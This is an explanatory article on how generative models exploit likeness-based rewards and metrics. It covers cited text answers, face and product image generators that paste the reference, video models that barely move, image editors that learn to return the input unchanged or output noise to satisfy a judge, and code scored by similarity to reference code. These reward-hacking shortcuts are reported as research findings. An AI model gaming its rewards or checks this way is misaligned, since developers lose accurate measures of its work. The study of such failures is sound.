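Perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from the lists of excerpts to the freest answers. Some of that gain came from quotation, which cuts irrelevant text out of the excerpts. But paraphrasing the quoted answers increased the time annotators needed to check a sentence by more than 40%, and sentences from the slowest system took about three times as long to check as quoted ones. Checking took longer even for sentences that their citations fully supported, so errors weren't the only cause.

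The table shows how many sentences lacked full support from their citations. The last column leaves out sentences with no citation, since a reader can spot those immediately.

| Answer | Average words | Not fully supported | Not fully supported despite a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 9.7% | 3.1% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Condensed | 33 | 14.8% | 11.9% |
| Free | 38 | 23.8% | 13.8% |
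| Gemini | 48 | 83.2% | 13.5% |

Condensed answers had a larger share of unsupported sentences than quoted ones but fewer in total, 115 compared with 134, because they were much shorter. Their errors were harder to see, though, because about 92 of the 115 had a citation that didn't fully support the sentence, compared with about 43 of the 134 in quoted answers.

Quotes were not always reliable evidence either. One answer stated that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, quoting word for word from a web page where the sentence was an option in a multiple-choice question.

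When annotators gave a quoted answer less than the top rating for usefulness, they gave the condensed version the top rating 89.6% of the time and the paraphrase 65.4%. Quoted answers fell short for different reasons on different tasks. Those to medical questions were usually too long, and those meant for third graders kept words such as "bicameral" and "synodical." When the question was whether two films had directors from the same country, the quoted answer identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but didn't include a direct "no."

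GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may support their paraphrases better. But those paraphrases may still not be quicker to check, because a reader has to compare their wording with the source's.

### When quotation is the better choice

Whether a model should quote depends mostly on how much harm an error would do. At the error rates that people found in RAGTruth, replacing 100 of a model's own sentences with copied ones would prevent about ten errors. Quoting would then be worthwhile if an error did more than about ten times as much harm as giving the reader a quoted sentence instead of a paraphrase. An error in a drug dose could easily do that much harm, but an error in a gift idea probably wouldn't. As models learn to paraphrase more accurately, an error has to be more harmful to justify quoting.

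The source also has to be in a form the reader can use. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for lawyers looking for relevant documents or doctors reading patient histories, because these readers know the terminology and draw their own conclusions. For explaining medical records to patients, they recommend paraphrased or condensed answers that experts check. This complicates Long and colleagues' case for copying in medicine, because a patient who can't tell when a paraphrase is wrong may not understand the original either.

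Quotation is most useful when readers will check it and can easily reach the original. It is less useful when the answer depends on combining several sources, and long quotations can create copyright problems.

Worledge and colleagues suggest that a system quote the most important claims in an answer and write the rest in its own words, as journalists do. If a truck driver asks about the harbor bridge, the system could tell the driver to find another route, then quote the sentence from the source that gives the date and the reason for the closure.

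## Images and videos scored by likeness to a reference picture

Image generators can draw a particular person, pet or product if the user supplies a reference image. Users usually ask for something the image doesn't show. For example, someone might upload a passport photo and ask for a picture of the same person laughing at a party. A good result keeps the person recognizable but changes the expression, the angle and the light.

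Text checkers can accept new wording, but the usual scores for images generated from a reference picture measure likeness to that picture. If a user supplies a passport photo and asks for an image of that person as a laughing guest, an unchanged copy of the photo would get the highest score.

### Why a pasted picture gets the highest score

Comparing two pictures pixel by pixel wouldn't work, because moving a face slightly to one side changes most of the pixels. Developers instead use a neural network that turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar pictures. ArcFace, a face-recognition network, produces 512 numbers for each face. The likeness of two pictures with embeddings $a$ and $b$ is their cosine similarity,

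$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the embeddings. The similarity is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An exact copy has the same embedding as the original, so it scores 1, and nothing can score higher. An image editor scored this way could also do well by returning the picture unchanged.

Two other common networks are CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) points out that both respond mainly to a picture's general content, shape and color. In one example, the reference picture shows a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head, and two generated beagles without the spot still got high scores.

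CLIP and DINO scores can also fall when a generator makes changes that the user requested. When Kilrain and colleagues compared real photographs of the same models of car, the average DINO similarity was only 0.434, partly because the backgrounds varied. A generator asked to move a car from a showroom to a mountain road can lose points for doing so, while an unchanged copy of the showroom photo scores 1.

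### Training a model to reconstruct its reference

A model can learn to paste in its reference image even if nobody rewards it for likeness. Most image generators learn by removing random noise that developers have added to a picture. A model that works from reference images is also given a reference image during this training. But few datasets contain many photographs of the same person, so developers often crop the reference face from the picture that the model has to recover.

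The right answer then contains an exact copy of the reference face. The model never has to predict how the person would look from another angle, because the reference and the answer always show the face from the same one.

*AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) reports this copying in a model that places several people's faces at chosen positions in a picture. Versions trained only by reconstruction put the faces in the right places, but they looked pasted in. When prompted for a line drawing, these versions hardly changed the style of the faces.

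Xu, Cheng and colleagues (*WithAnyone*, 2025; ICLR 2026) tried to prevent this by using two photos of each person, one as the reference and the other as the picture to recover. They collected about 500,000 group photos of celebrities and hundreds of individual photos of each celebrity. Their model, also named WithAnyone, first trained on reconstruction for 60,000 steps, because that task is easier and can use photos of unidentified people. For the next 30,000 steps, half of the training examples used a different photo of the same person as the reference.

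Xu and colleagues still used ArcFace likeness in training, but measured it against the picture to be recovered. With paired photographs, copying the reference no longer gets the top score. They also trained the model to make each generated face unlike those of thousands of other people, which made the faces more recognizable.

To test the effect of the paired photographs, they trained another version by reconstruction throughout. On pictures of two people, its faces scored 0.625 for likeness to the reference, compared with 0.551 for the version trained with paired photographs. The two versions scored almost the same for likeness to a held-out photograph of the same person, at 0.406 and 0.405. The paired photographs reduced copying without making the faces less accurate.

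### A measure of copying for faces

Xu and colleagues built a test set of 435 cases. Each has one to four reference photographs, a held-out target that shows the same people in another photograph, and a prompt describing the target. For each generated face, they measure likeness to the reference and to the target, then combine the two in a copy-paste score:

$$M = \frac{\theta_{gt} - \theta_{gr}}{\theta_{tr}}$$

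Here $\theta_{gt}$ is the angle between the embeddings of the generated face and the target, $\theta_{gr}$ the angle between the generated face and the reference, and $\theta_{tr}$ the angle between the target and the reference. If the model copies the reference face exactly, $\theta_{gr}$ is zero and $\theta_{gt}$ equals $\theta_{tr}$, so the score is 1. A face identical to the target scores −1, and a face equally close to both photographs scores 0.

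InstantID, a face generator from 2024, had an average likeness of 0.464 to the target and 0.734 to the reference in pictures of one person. These correspond to angles of 62.4 and 42.8 degrees. The target and the reference had a likeness of 0.521 to each other, or 58.6 degrees. For WithAnyone, the likenesses of 0.460 and 0.578 correspond to 62.6 and 54.7 degrees. The copy-paste scores are therefore

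$$M_{\text{InstantID}} = \frac{62.4 - 42.8}{58.6} \approx 0.33 \qquad\qquad M_{\text{WithAnyone}} = \frac{62.6 - 54.7}{58.6} \approx 0.13$$

The published scores are slightly different, probably because they average the scores of individual pictures, while this calculation starts from average likenesses.

| Pictures of one person | Likeness to held-out target | Likeness to reference | Published copy-paste score |
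|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted reference | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |

InstantID's faces resembled the reference much more than a second real photograph of the same person did (0.734 compared with 0.521). This extra likeness hardly helped InstantID match the target, on which it scored almost the same as WithAnyone. A developer who measured only likeness to the reference would have thought InstantID was far better.

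A low copy-paste score means little unless the face is also recognizable. A stranger's face is about equally far from both photographs, so it scores close to 0. One of Yuan's early versions scored 0.002 because its likenesses to the two photographs were only 0.160 and 0.161. Xu and colleagues therefore rank models by copy-paste score only if their likeness to the target exceeds a threshold, which is 0.40 for pictures of one person.

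They also asked ten people to rank 230 sets of pictures. The copy-paste score correlated moderately with the participants' rankings of copying (0.44), and likeness to the target correlated more weakly with their rankings of resemblance (0.33). The participants ranked WithAnyone best on average for resemblance, lack of copying, prompt following and visual quality.

Users may want to keep a hairstyle or a pair of glasses from the reference photo. WithAnyone has an optional setting that passes on more of these details, and turning it up also increases copying.

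### How pasting wins against a held-out photograph

Xu and colleagues made likeness to the held-out target their main measure because they think it penalizes excessive copying. Under this measure, a pasted reference no longer gets a perfect score, but it still scores 0.521, higher than every model they tested on pictures of one person. It scores higher because the pasted face is a real photograph of the right person, while the generated faces are imperfect likenesses. If used as a reward, this measure would favor pasting until a model could draw people accurately enough to beat 0.521.

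The same thing happened when Yuan compared versions of AnyPhoto on pictures of three or four people. A version trained only by reconstruction scored 0.494 for likeness to the target and 0.518 for copy-paste. The finished model copied far less, scoring 0.186 for copy-paste, but scored only 0.424 for likeness. Anyone choosing by likeness to the target would have picked the version that pasted faces.

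Yuan's results also show why it is hard to remove likeness from training altogether. Swapping in other photographs of the same person and degrading the reference faces reduced the copy-paste score to 0.071, but also lowered likeness to the target to 0.215. The model recovered most of the lost likeness only when Yuan added a training signal based on ArcFace.

Kilrain and colleagues tried a stricter comparison, using each generated picture to search about 100 real photographs of ten similar subjects, such as ten zebras. The generator had not received any of these photographs. A generated picture scores well if photographs of the right zebra come first in the results. This method detects missing details that CLIP and DINO similarity miss, but pasted subjects still got almost perfect scores. The researchers recommend using the score alongside others, such as a measure of how well the picture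 follows the prompt.

### Separating identity from layout

Adding a reward for following the prompt may not be enough to make a model both follow the prompt and preserve the identity of the subject in the reference picture. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) used one reward for each goal with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several outputs for the same prompt. With equal weights, the model learned to preserve identity, but its ability to follow prompts collapsed. Giving the prompt reward 1.5 times the weight prevented the collapse, but the model then learned identity poorly.

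*DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity score that matches corresponding parts of the subject in two pictures, such as a dog's ear in each, and calculates the share of matched parts that look alike. In principle, the subject can move, for example by turning its head, without losing points.

But when they trained FLUX.1 Kontext on this score alone, the model tended to keep the reference's pose and viewpoint, and sometimes its visual style even when the prompt asked for another. An identity score can evidently reward copying even if it doesn't compare layouts directly, perhaps because parts are easiest to match when nothing has moved.

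Wang, Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of layout. It divides each picture into a grid and calculates how similar each cell is to the others in that picture, which gives a map of how the picture's parts are arranged. The layout difference $d$ is 1 minus the correlation between the two pictures' maps, so an exact copy gets 0.

Rewarding layout difference alone also went wrong. The model could raise it by drawing something unrelated to the subject, or by adding fine textures that altered the map without changing the pose. Averaging neighboring cells reduced the textures. To keep the subject recognizable, the researchers added a penalty for any picture whose identity score $v$ fell below 0.5:

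$$R = \begin{cases} d & \text{if } v \ge 0.5 \\ d - 5\,(0.5 - v)^2 & \text{if } v < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A picture with a layout difference of 0.7 earns a reward of 0.7 if its identity score is 0.6, 0.5 if the score is 0.3, and −0.55 if the score is 0. A pasted reference earns 0 despite its perfect identity score. Raising the identity score above the threshold earns nothing extra, so the reward doesn't push the model to keep moving closer to the reference.

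The researchers trained the model first on layout difference, then on the combined reward. They tested it on 150 subjects with nine prompts each. The table's scores for both likeness and layout use DINO because the training rewards came from a different network.

| Training of FLUX.1 Kontext | Likeness to reference | Layout difference | Prompt following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.433 | 0.283 |
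| Identity reward only | 0.670 | 0.383 | 0.278 |
| Layout reward only | 0.520 | 0.489 | 0.287 |
| DivRL | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.279 |

DivRL raised layout difference by about 5% with no loss of likeness, which neither reward achieved alone. However, the improvement was small, prompt following fell slightly, and a separate measure of how closely the subject's outline matched the reference did not change. The results are stronger evidence that identity rewards encourage copied layouts than that DivRL solves the problem.

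### Testing video models on unseen views

Video generators also work from reference images. Developers usually let them make any video that fits the prompt, then score its likeness to those images. A model can score well by showing a product only from the side seen in the photo. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposed anchored evaluation, in which the model has to reproduce a particular held-out video of the subject, and introduced two such tests.

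Their viewpoint test uses 100 scanned objects, such as a teapot or a toy train. Software uses one picture of an object and its depth measurements to work out how the visible surfaces would look as a camera moves around it. Surfaces hidden in that picture leave holes. The video model has to fill these holes using three reference images of the object from other viewpoints. The researchers then compare the video with correct views of the scanned object.

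The recovery test uses real demonstration videos of 100 products on Amazon, such as a backpack being opened. The researchers mix each video with noise:

$$z = (1 - \sigma)\,z_{\text{video}} + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

where $z_{\text{video}}$ is the compressed video, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is 0.972. The original video makes up only 2.8% of this mixture, enough to leave a faint trace of its layout and movement. The model has to remove the noise, using three product photos taken in other surroundings to restore the product's appearance. The score is the likeness between the product in the restored video and in the original.

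Pasting in a reference photo works less well here than it did against Xu and colleagues' held-out photographs, because the visible surfaces or the noisy video already determine much of what the new video has to show. A photo from another angle won't fit.

Wang, Deng and colleagues also repeated both tests with reference images taken from the held-out video itself, so that copying them would help. They call the resulting improvement the copying gain. For VACE-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, the recovery score rose from 0.762 to 0.920 and the viewpoint score from 0.816 to 0.865, for an average gain of 0.104. All scores below are averages of two embedding similarities.

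| Model | Conventional score | Recovery test | Viewpoint test | Copying gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VACE-14B | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.816 | 0.104 |
| SkyReels-A2-14B | 0.728 | 0.722 | 0.819 | 0.086 |
| Kaleido-14B | 0.694 | 0.739 | 0.805 | 0.066 |
| Phantom-1.3B | 0.685 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.065 |
| VACE-1.3B | 0.666 | 0.720 | 0.821 | 0.065 |
| MAGREF-14B | 0.644 | 0.745 | 0.806 | 0.062 |
| Phantom-14B | 0.633 | 0.784 | 0.849 | 0.053 |

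VACE-14B has the highest conventional score and Phantom-14B the lowest, but Phantom-14B leads both anchored tests. The conventional score correlates with the copying gain at 0.91, and the two measures rank the models in almost the same order, although seven models are a small sample. Conventional scores therefore seem to measure largely how well a model uses a picture it can copy.

Any good model should do better when it receives a picture of the right answer, so a large copying gain isn't a fault in itself. Phantom-14B's small gain partly reflects a weakness, because it tended to invent a new view even when its references included the correct one. With those references, VACE-14B did better on both tests. Wang, Deng and colleagues conclude that none of the seven models has learned when to copy and when to work out something new.

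When VACE-14B and SkyReels-A2 received the correct final view in the viewpoint test, they reproduced it well at the end of the video, but the object's appearance drifted as the camera moved there. SkyReels-A2's likeness to the correct views was 0.845 at frame 21, 0.823 at frame 33 and 0.870 at frame 49, the last frame.

### Human preferences and training data

To check the scores, Wang, Deng and colleagues collected 2,000 human preferences between pairs of videos. They ranked the models by these preferences and compared that ranking with each automatic one. The rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.91 for the anchored tests, with either kind of reference image, but only 0.14 for the conventional score.

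The raters had different instructions in the two cases, which may explain part of this gap. For the anchored tests they saw the correct video, so they were judging much the same thing that the automatic score measures. For the conventional test they judged overall video quality as well as likeness, and the researchers told them to prefer the video with fewer unnatural signs of copying if two videos seemed otherwise comparable. A score that measures only likeness couldn't be expected to match those judgments closely. Still, the raters found Phantom-14B and VACE-14B about equally faithful to their subjects, even though the conventional score ranks them at opposite ends.

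Training data may explain why the models behave differently. In training, Phantom used a reference image and a target video from different clips of the same subject, while VACE and SkyReels-A2 used a reference cut out of the target clip, as in reconstruction training for images. The models also differ in design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the data. Xu and colleagues' experiment with and without paired photographs is better evidence, because the two versions of their model were otherwise the same.

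The pattern also appeared in 50 clips of people talking. Phantom-14B had the highest face likeness when the reference frames came from outside the clip, and VACE-14B when they came from inside it.

Anchored evaluation requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't offer for their commercial models. Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore tried an approximate version of the viewpoint test on 30 objects. Two commercial models, Kling O3 and Seedance 2.0, scored 0.849 and 0.836, ahead of VACE-14B at 0.799. Newer commercial systems may be better at working out hidden surfaces, but the approximation is too rough to show how much they rely on copying.

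### Videos that barely move

Many video generators can animate a single picture, using it as the first frame. The video often hardly moves, even when the prompt describes action, such as a boy jumping in mud. Repeating the first frame is the video equivalent of pasting the reference image and, like pasting, it can result from ordinary training without a likeness reward.

*Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced the problem to training, when the model receives a noisy video and a clean picture from it, usually the first frame. Heavy noise leaves little usable information about movement in the video, while the clean picture still shows in detail what most frames look like, so the model learns to rely on the picture. When the researchers added heavy noise to real videos and had models predict the originals,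 the predicted videos had much less motion than the real ones.

They called this conditional image leakage and tried two remedies. One was to start generation at a slightly lower noise level, where the model relies less on the picture. The other was to add noise to the picture during training, adding more when the video was noisier. Both increased movement, but too much noise on the picture made the video less faithful to it.

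The problem persists in newer models. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) generated 50 videos from text, then gave each video's first frame and prompt to the image-to-video version of the same model. The new videos had less motion. The model's attention weights determine how much each part of a video draws on every other part. In the image-to-video version, later frames gave much more weight to the first frame.

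To test whether this caused the lack of movement, they subtracted a number $\gamma$ from the attention scores linking later frames to the first one. This multiplies the corresponding weights by $e^{-\gamma}$ before the model rescales them, so a $\gamma$ of 0.6 reduces the first frame's weight by about 45% relative to the others. Positive values of $\gamma$ increased movement and negative values reduced it, which is good evidence that attention to the first frame is at least part of the cause.

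The researchers made this adjustment only in the early steps of generation, which largely determine how a video moves. For Wan 2.2, a recent open model, a standard motion score rose from 51.7 to 64.8, while video quality stayed almost the same (58.0 before, 57.7 after). A second motion score rose only from 2.83 to 2.84. But 30 people who compared the videos chose the adjusted ones most often for both movement and faithfulness to the first frame. Larger values of $\gamma$ eventually make the subject's appearance less consistent.

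Adding a likeness reward can make this stiffness worse. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-to-video model to increase the ArcFace similarity between the generated face and the face in the real video. When they trained it without a KL penalty and a second safeguard, the faces stayed too close to the input picture, showed little expression and matched the prompt poorly. They call this reward hacking because these stiff faces scored higher for likeness than those from the model with both safeguards.

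## Image editors that return the picture unchanged

An image editor takes a picture and an instruction, such as "make the car red," and must carry out the instruction without changing anything else. Editors often change more than they were asked to. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes editors that alter a person's hair and skin when asked to add glasses, or change the lighting of a whole scene when asked to remove a sign.

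Developers reward image editors for preserving the source as well as for following the instruction. Rewarding preservation makes more sense for editing than for generating new pictures of a person from a reference photo, because a correct edit is mostly identical to its source. But an editor that returns the picture unchanged preserves all of it, so a model can learn to do this if the reward for preservation is large enough.

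### A weighted sum that favored doing nothing

This happened when Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-Image-Edit, an open model that was already a good editor, in *Trust Your Critic*. Their judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, is a vision-language model, which can read both pictures and text. It gives each edit two scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers convert to a scale from 0 to 1. The execution score measures only whether the requested changes are present, and the consistency score measures only whether anything else changed. An unchanged picture should therefore get the lowest score for execution and the highest for consistency.

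The first reward was 0.5 × consistency + 0.5 × execution. The model learned to return pictures almost identical to its input because, the researchers say, it could raise consistency much more easily than execution. Increasing the weight on execution to 0.6 helped only partly.

The invented scores below show why. The last column uses the product rule that the researchers adopted next.

| Edit | Consistency | Execution | Equal weights | 0.6 on execution | Product rule |
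|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged picture | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Weak edit | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Good edit | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Under a weighted sum, an edit scores higher than the unchanged picture only if its execution score makes up for the consistency it loses. An edit with a consistency of 0.5 needs an execution score above 0.5 if the weights are equal, or above 0.33 if execution has a weight of 0.6. The weak edit's execution score is below both thresholds.

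The good edit scores highest under every rule, so it's surprising that a capable editor stopped editing. One possible reason is that training compares several attempts at the same edit. If they all follow the instruction about equally well, their scores differ only in consistency, and training favors the attempt that changed the picture least. Over many steps, this could weaken the edits until returning the picture unchanged scored higher than they did. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

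A much larger weight on execution would remove the incentive to copy, but consistency would then hardly count. The 0.6 weight already seems to have caused some of this trouble. The researchers write in the main text that the shortcut remained, and in an appendix that the model put too little emphasis on consistency.

### Multiplying by execution

Zhao and colleagues solved the problem by multiplying:

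$$R = \text{execution} \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times \text{consistency})$$

Consistency now only determines how much of the execution score the model keeps, from 60% to 100%. An unchanged picture earns no reward because its execution score is zero.

The researchers compared the rewards on two sets of editing tasks, GEdit-Bench, scored out of 10, and ImgEdit, scored out of 5.

| Reward | GEdit: following the instruction | GEdit: picture quality | GEdit: overall | ImgEdit: overall |
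|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 on execution | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

The model trained with equal weights had the best picture quality but almost never followed the instruction. A quality score can't detect this failure, since an unedited picture has no editing flaws.

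The product rule prevented the collapse, but it improved the original model only modestly. The score for following instructions rose by 0.10 and the score for picture quality by 0.34. The improved model, trained on only 2,400 examples, had the highest overall GEdit score in the researchers' comparison. A rival version of the same model, trained on 27,000 examples, scored slightly lower on GEdit (7.76) and slightly higher on ImgEdit (4.48).

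The choice of judge also affected the instruction score. When the researchers replaced FIRM-Edit-8B as the judge with general-purpose models, the score fell below its starting point, to 8.04 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 7.94 with a 32-billion-parameter one.

### Comparing only the product

In advertising, an image editor may have to put a cereal box on a breakfast tray without changing the box's label. The background is supposed to change, so Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, tried a reward that cut the product out of the original and edited pictures and compared only those regions, so that a new background would not lower the model's score.

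The model still learned to reproduce its input with minimal changes. Changing the background did not affect the reward, but redrawing the product in a new scene risked small differences, so copying the whole picture was the safest way to match the product.

The table shows results for another version of Qwen-Image-Edit. GPT-5.1 gave the last four scores, each out of 10. The composition score covers visual appeal and how well the picture fits the instruction.

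| Reward | Product similarity (DINO) | Same product | Correct text | Composition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.708 | 8.46 | 7.60 | 8.25 | 8.10 |
| Product region only | 0.880 | 9.09 | 9.21 | 5.39 | 7.90 |
| EditReward | 0.781 | 8.76 | 8.95 | 8.31 | 8.68 |
| Cyclic reward | 0.799 | 8.89 | 8.89 | 8.34 | 8.71 |

The copying model had the best scores for similarity, product and text. Its average was only 0.2 below the original model's, because two of the three scores in that average measure preservation. Averaging hid much of the failure, as a weighted sum can in training.

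The cyclic reward compares descriptions instead of pictures. Khanna and colleagues generated their product pictures from written descriptions, so they had a description of each one. After an edit, a vision-language model describes the product in the new picture, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the new description and the original. A second reward, with equal weight, checks the spelling on the label. Together with an earlier round of training on example edits, this cut the label's error score from 1.07 to 0.21.

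A description leaves out most visual detail, so a carefully redrawn product can score about as well as a pasted one. This reduces the advantage of copying, but the cyclic reward doesn't penalize it, because an unchanged picture still shows the right product with the right text and neither reward checks the background. EditReward, a general judge that also uses the instruction, did almost as well.

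Another approach is to describe the whole picture the user wants. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) uses a captioner so that a reward designed for text-to-image generation can score edits. If the caption includes the requested change, an unchanged picture should match it poorly.

### Better judges of preservation

Editors can also learn to change too much. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Edit-GRPO* that an earlier training method, Edit-R1, raised FLUX.1 Kontext's instruction score from 6.58 to 7.32. But its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel agreement with the original picture, fell from 22.36 to 19.53. Their own method rewards the model for carrying out the edit inside the target region and preserving the picture outside it. This raised pixel agreement to 22.91, but it raised the instruction score only to 6.81, a gain less than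 a third of Edit-R1's.

It is hard to judge whether an edit has preserved the rest of a picture, because a small change to a logo or a face is easy to miss. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for this task alone. During training, they guided its reasoning and scores with two versions of the judge that were also given matching close-ups of the original and edited pictures. The trained judge needs only the full pictures and the editing instruction.

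The researchers showed several judges pairs of edits and counted how often each judge agreed with people about which edit preserved more of the original picture. They then used the judges to train Qwen-Image-2.1. The last three columns show preservation scores after training, out of 10 for the two GEdit tests and out of 5 for KRIS-Bench.

| Judge | Agreement with people | GEdit v1 | GEdit v2 | KRIS-Bench |
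|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.73 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 8.95 | 8.94 | 3.86 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

FIRM's judge did little better than guessing, even though Zhao and colleagues had trained a good editor with it. Their product rule may have worked despite a poor consistency score because consistency affects at most 40% of the reward.

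PreserveReward is a better judge of preservation, but these results don't show that it trains a better editor. All three tests measure how much of the source the editor preserves, so an unchanged picture should get a perfect score. Li and colleagues show examples in which their editor followed the instruction, but they don't report a score for how well it follows instructions overall. A developer would still have to combine their judge with a reliable measure of whether the edit happened.

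### Separate penalties for missing and unwanted changes

Chen and colleagues reward both tasks without asking a judge for a numerical rating. For each instruction, FLUX.1 Kontext makes 16 attempts. A vision-language model lists what is missing from each attempt and any unrequested changes. A language model merges these lists into two shared checklists, and the vision-language model then checks every attempt against them. This takes 33 model calls and about 16 seconds on the researchers' hardware.

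Each attempt loses one point per missing change and, in a separate count, one point per unwanted change. The researchers standardize each count within the group, as GRPO does with rewards, before combining the two:

$$A = 0.3\,A_{\text{missing}} + 0.7\,A_{\text{unwanted}}$$

Training raised the average EditScore, an automatic rating of edits out of 10, from 5.21 to 5.88 across four sets of tasks. On 600 examples, pixels outside the target region changed 8.4% less than before. The model's score for following instructions rose from 6.60 to 7.35 while its consistency score barely changed (8.36 to 8.31), so it was not simply editing less.

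Both penalties were necessary. With only the penalty for missing changes, the model edited too much and its EditScore fell to 4.09. Adding the two counts before standardizing them gave a score of 4.35, apparently because the count that varied more dominated the sum.

When trained with only the penalty for unwanted changes, the model learned to produce noise rather than take the obvious shortcut of returning the picture unchanged. The judge found no unwanted changes in the noise, but the EditScore fell to about zero.

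The full method is still a weighted sum, so it doesn't rule out copying. Suppose a group has four attempts. One returns the picture unchanged, so it misses the one requested change but adds no unwanted ones. Another fails to make the edit and adds two unwanted changes. The other two make the edit but add one unwanted change each. The unchanged picture's advantage is 0.3 × (−1) for the missing change plus 0.7 × 1.41 for avoiding unwanted ones, or about 0.69, compared with 0.30 for each successful edit. With equal weights, each successful edit would have the larger advantage, 0.50 compared with 0.21 for the unchanged picture.

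Chen and colleagues did not see their model collapse into copying, perhaps because the starting model rarely returned a nearly unchanged picture. In a blind comparison on 60 examples, ten people preferred the edits from Chen and colleagues' model 61% of the time and those from a model trained on EditScore's own ratings for instruction following and consistency 23% of the time. They called the rest ties.

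### What a product rule gives up

Multiplying the execution score by the preservation score gives the model little guidance when execution is near zero. When execution is exactly zero, a failed edit that kept the background intact gets the same reward as one that ruined it. If every attempt at a difficult instruction scores zero on execution, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that instruction. A weighted sum would still give the attempts different rewards, but the highest would go to those closest to the unchanged picture.

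Small scoring errors can also have large effects under Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image models that still divides by the standard deviation. If 15 of 16 attempts score 0 and the judge mistakenly gives the other 0.02, its advantage is about 3.9, the same as if it had scored 0.8.

Stricter rules leave even more attempts without a useful signal. *Rubric-CEPR* (2026) accepts an edit only if it passes every available check and the geometric mean of its edit and preservation scores is high enough. *DARS* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict rule. It trains one model to plan an edit and another to draw it. The planner's reward always counts the requested change, but counts preservation only after the change passes a threshold. The drawing model still trains on a weighted sum.

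Zhao and colleagues' formula also penalizes excessive changes only lightly. An edit that follows the instruction perfectly but has a consistency of zero earns 0.6. An edit that only half follows the instruction but preserves everything else earns 0.5, though someone retouching a family photo might well prefer it.

The product depends most on the judge that scores execution. If the judge gives an unchanged picture 2 out of 5 instead of 1, the picture's execution score and reward both rise to 0.25, just above the weak edit's 0.24. FIRM's judge differed from people's execution scores by an average of 0.53 points on the five-point scale, so a one-point error is plausible. *SpatialReward* (2026) warns its judge that the two pictures may look identical because the edit failed. According to *EditScore* (2025), earlier open-source judges were too unreliable for stable reinforcement learning on edits.

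Even a rising execution score doesn't guarantee that the edit happened. In one example from *FASTER* (2026), the request was for sunglasses. Optimizing the picture for CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches text, raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356 without adding sunglasses. Another form of guidance produced visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271. A reward that multiplied consistency by execution, using CLIPScore for execution, would have favored the picture without sunglasses unless that picture's consistency was much lower.

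## Code judged by its likeness to existing code

A computer can run a program and check the result, which it can't do with a summary or a picture. Running tests is therefore the most direct way to reward a model for writing code that works. But many programming tasks have no tests, and tests can be slow and expensive to run, so some developers reward a model for writing code that resembles what people have already written.

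*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers on training models to program. It describes rewards for similarity to existing code in code completion, where the model often writes a fragment that can't run by itself, and in repairing security flaws, where reliable tests are often missing.

The existing code is usually a reference answer that the model doesn't see, but the model can still match it without working out a solution. If the task calls for only a small change, the model can copy its input unchanged. If the reference was in its training data, the model may reproduce it.

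### A wrong copy and a correct rewrite

Suppose the reference is this Python function, which adds up a list of prices.

```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

Here are three other versions of it. The first has a minus sign in place of the plus. The second only renames the variables, so `result` becomes `s` and `p` becomes `x`. The third replaces the four-line body with `return sum(prices)`, which uses Python's built-in addition function.

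Edit similarity starts from $d$, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one program into the other. It divides $d$ by the length of the longer program:

$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer program}}$$

BLEU measures how many of the output's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. The reference has 21 tokens if every name, number and symbol counts as one.

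| Version | Edit similarity | BLEU | Result for prices 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus instead of plus | 0.95 | 0.87 | −5 (wrong) |
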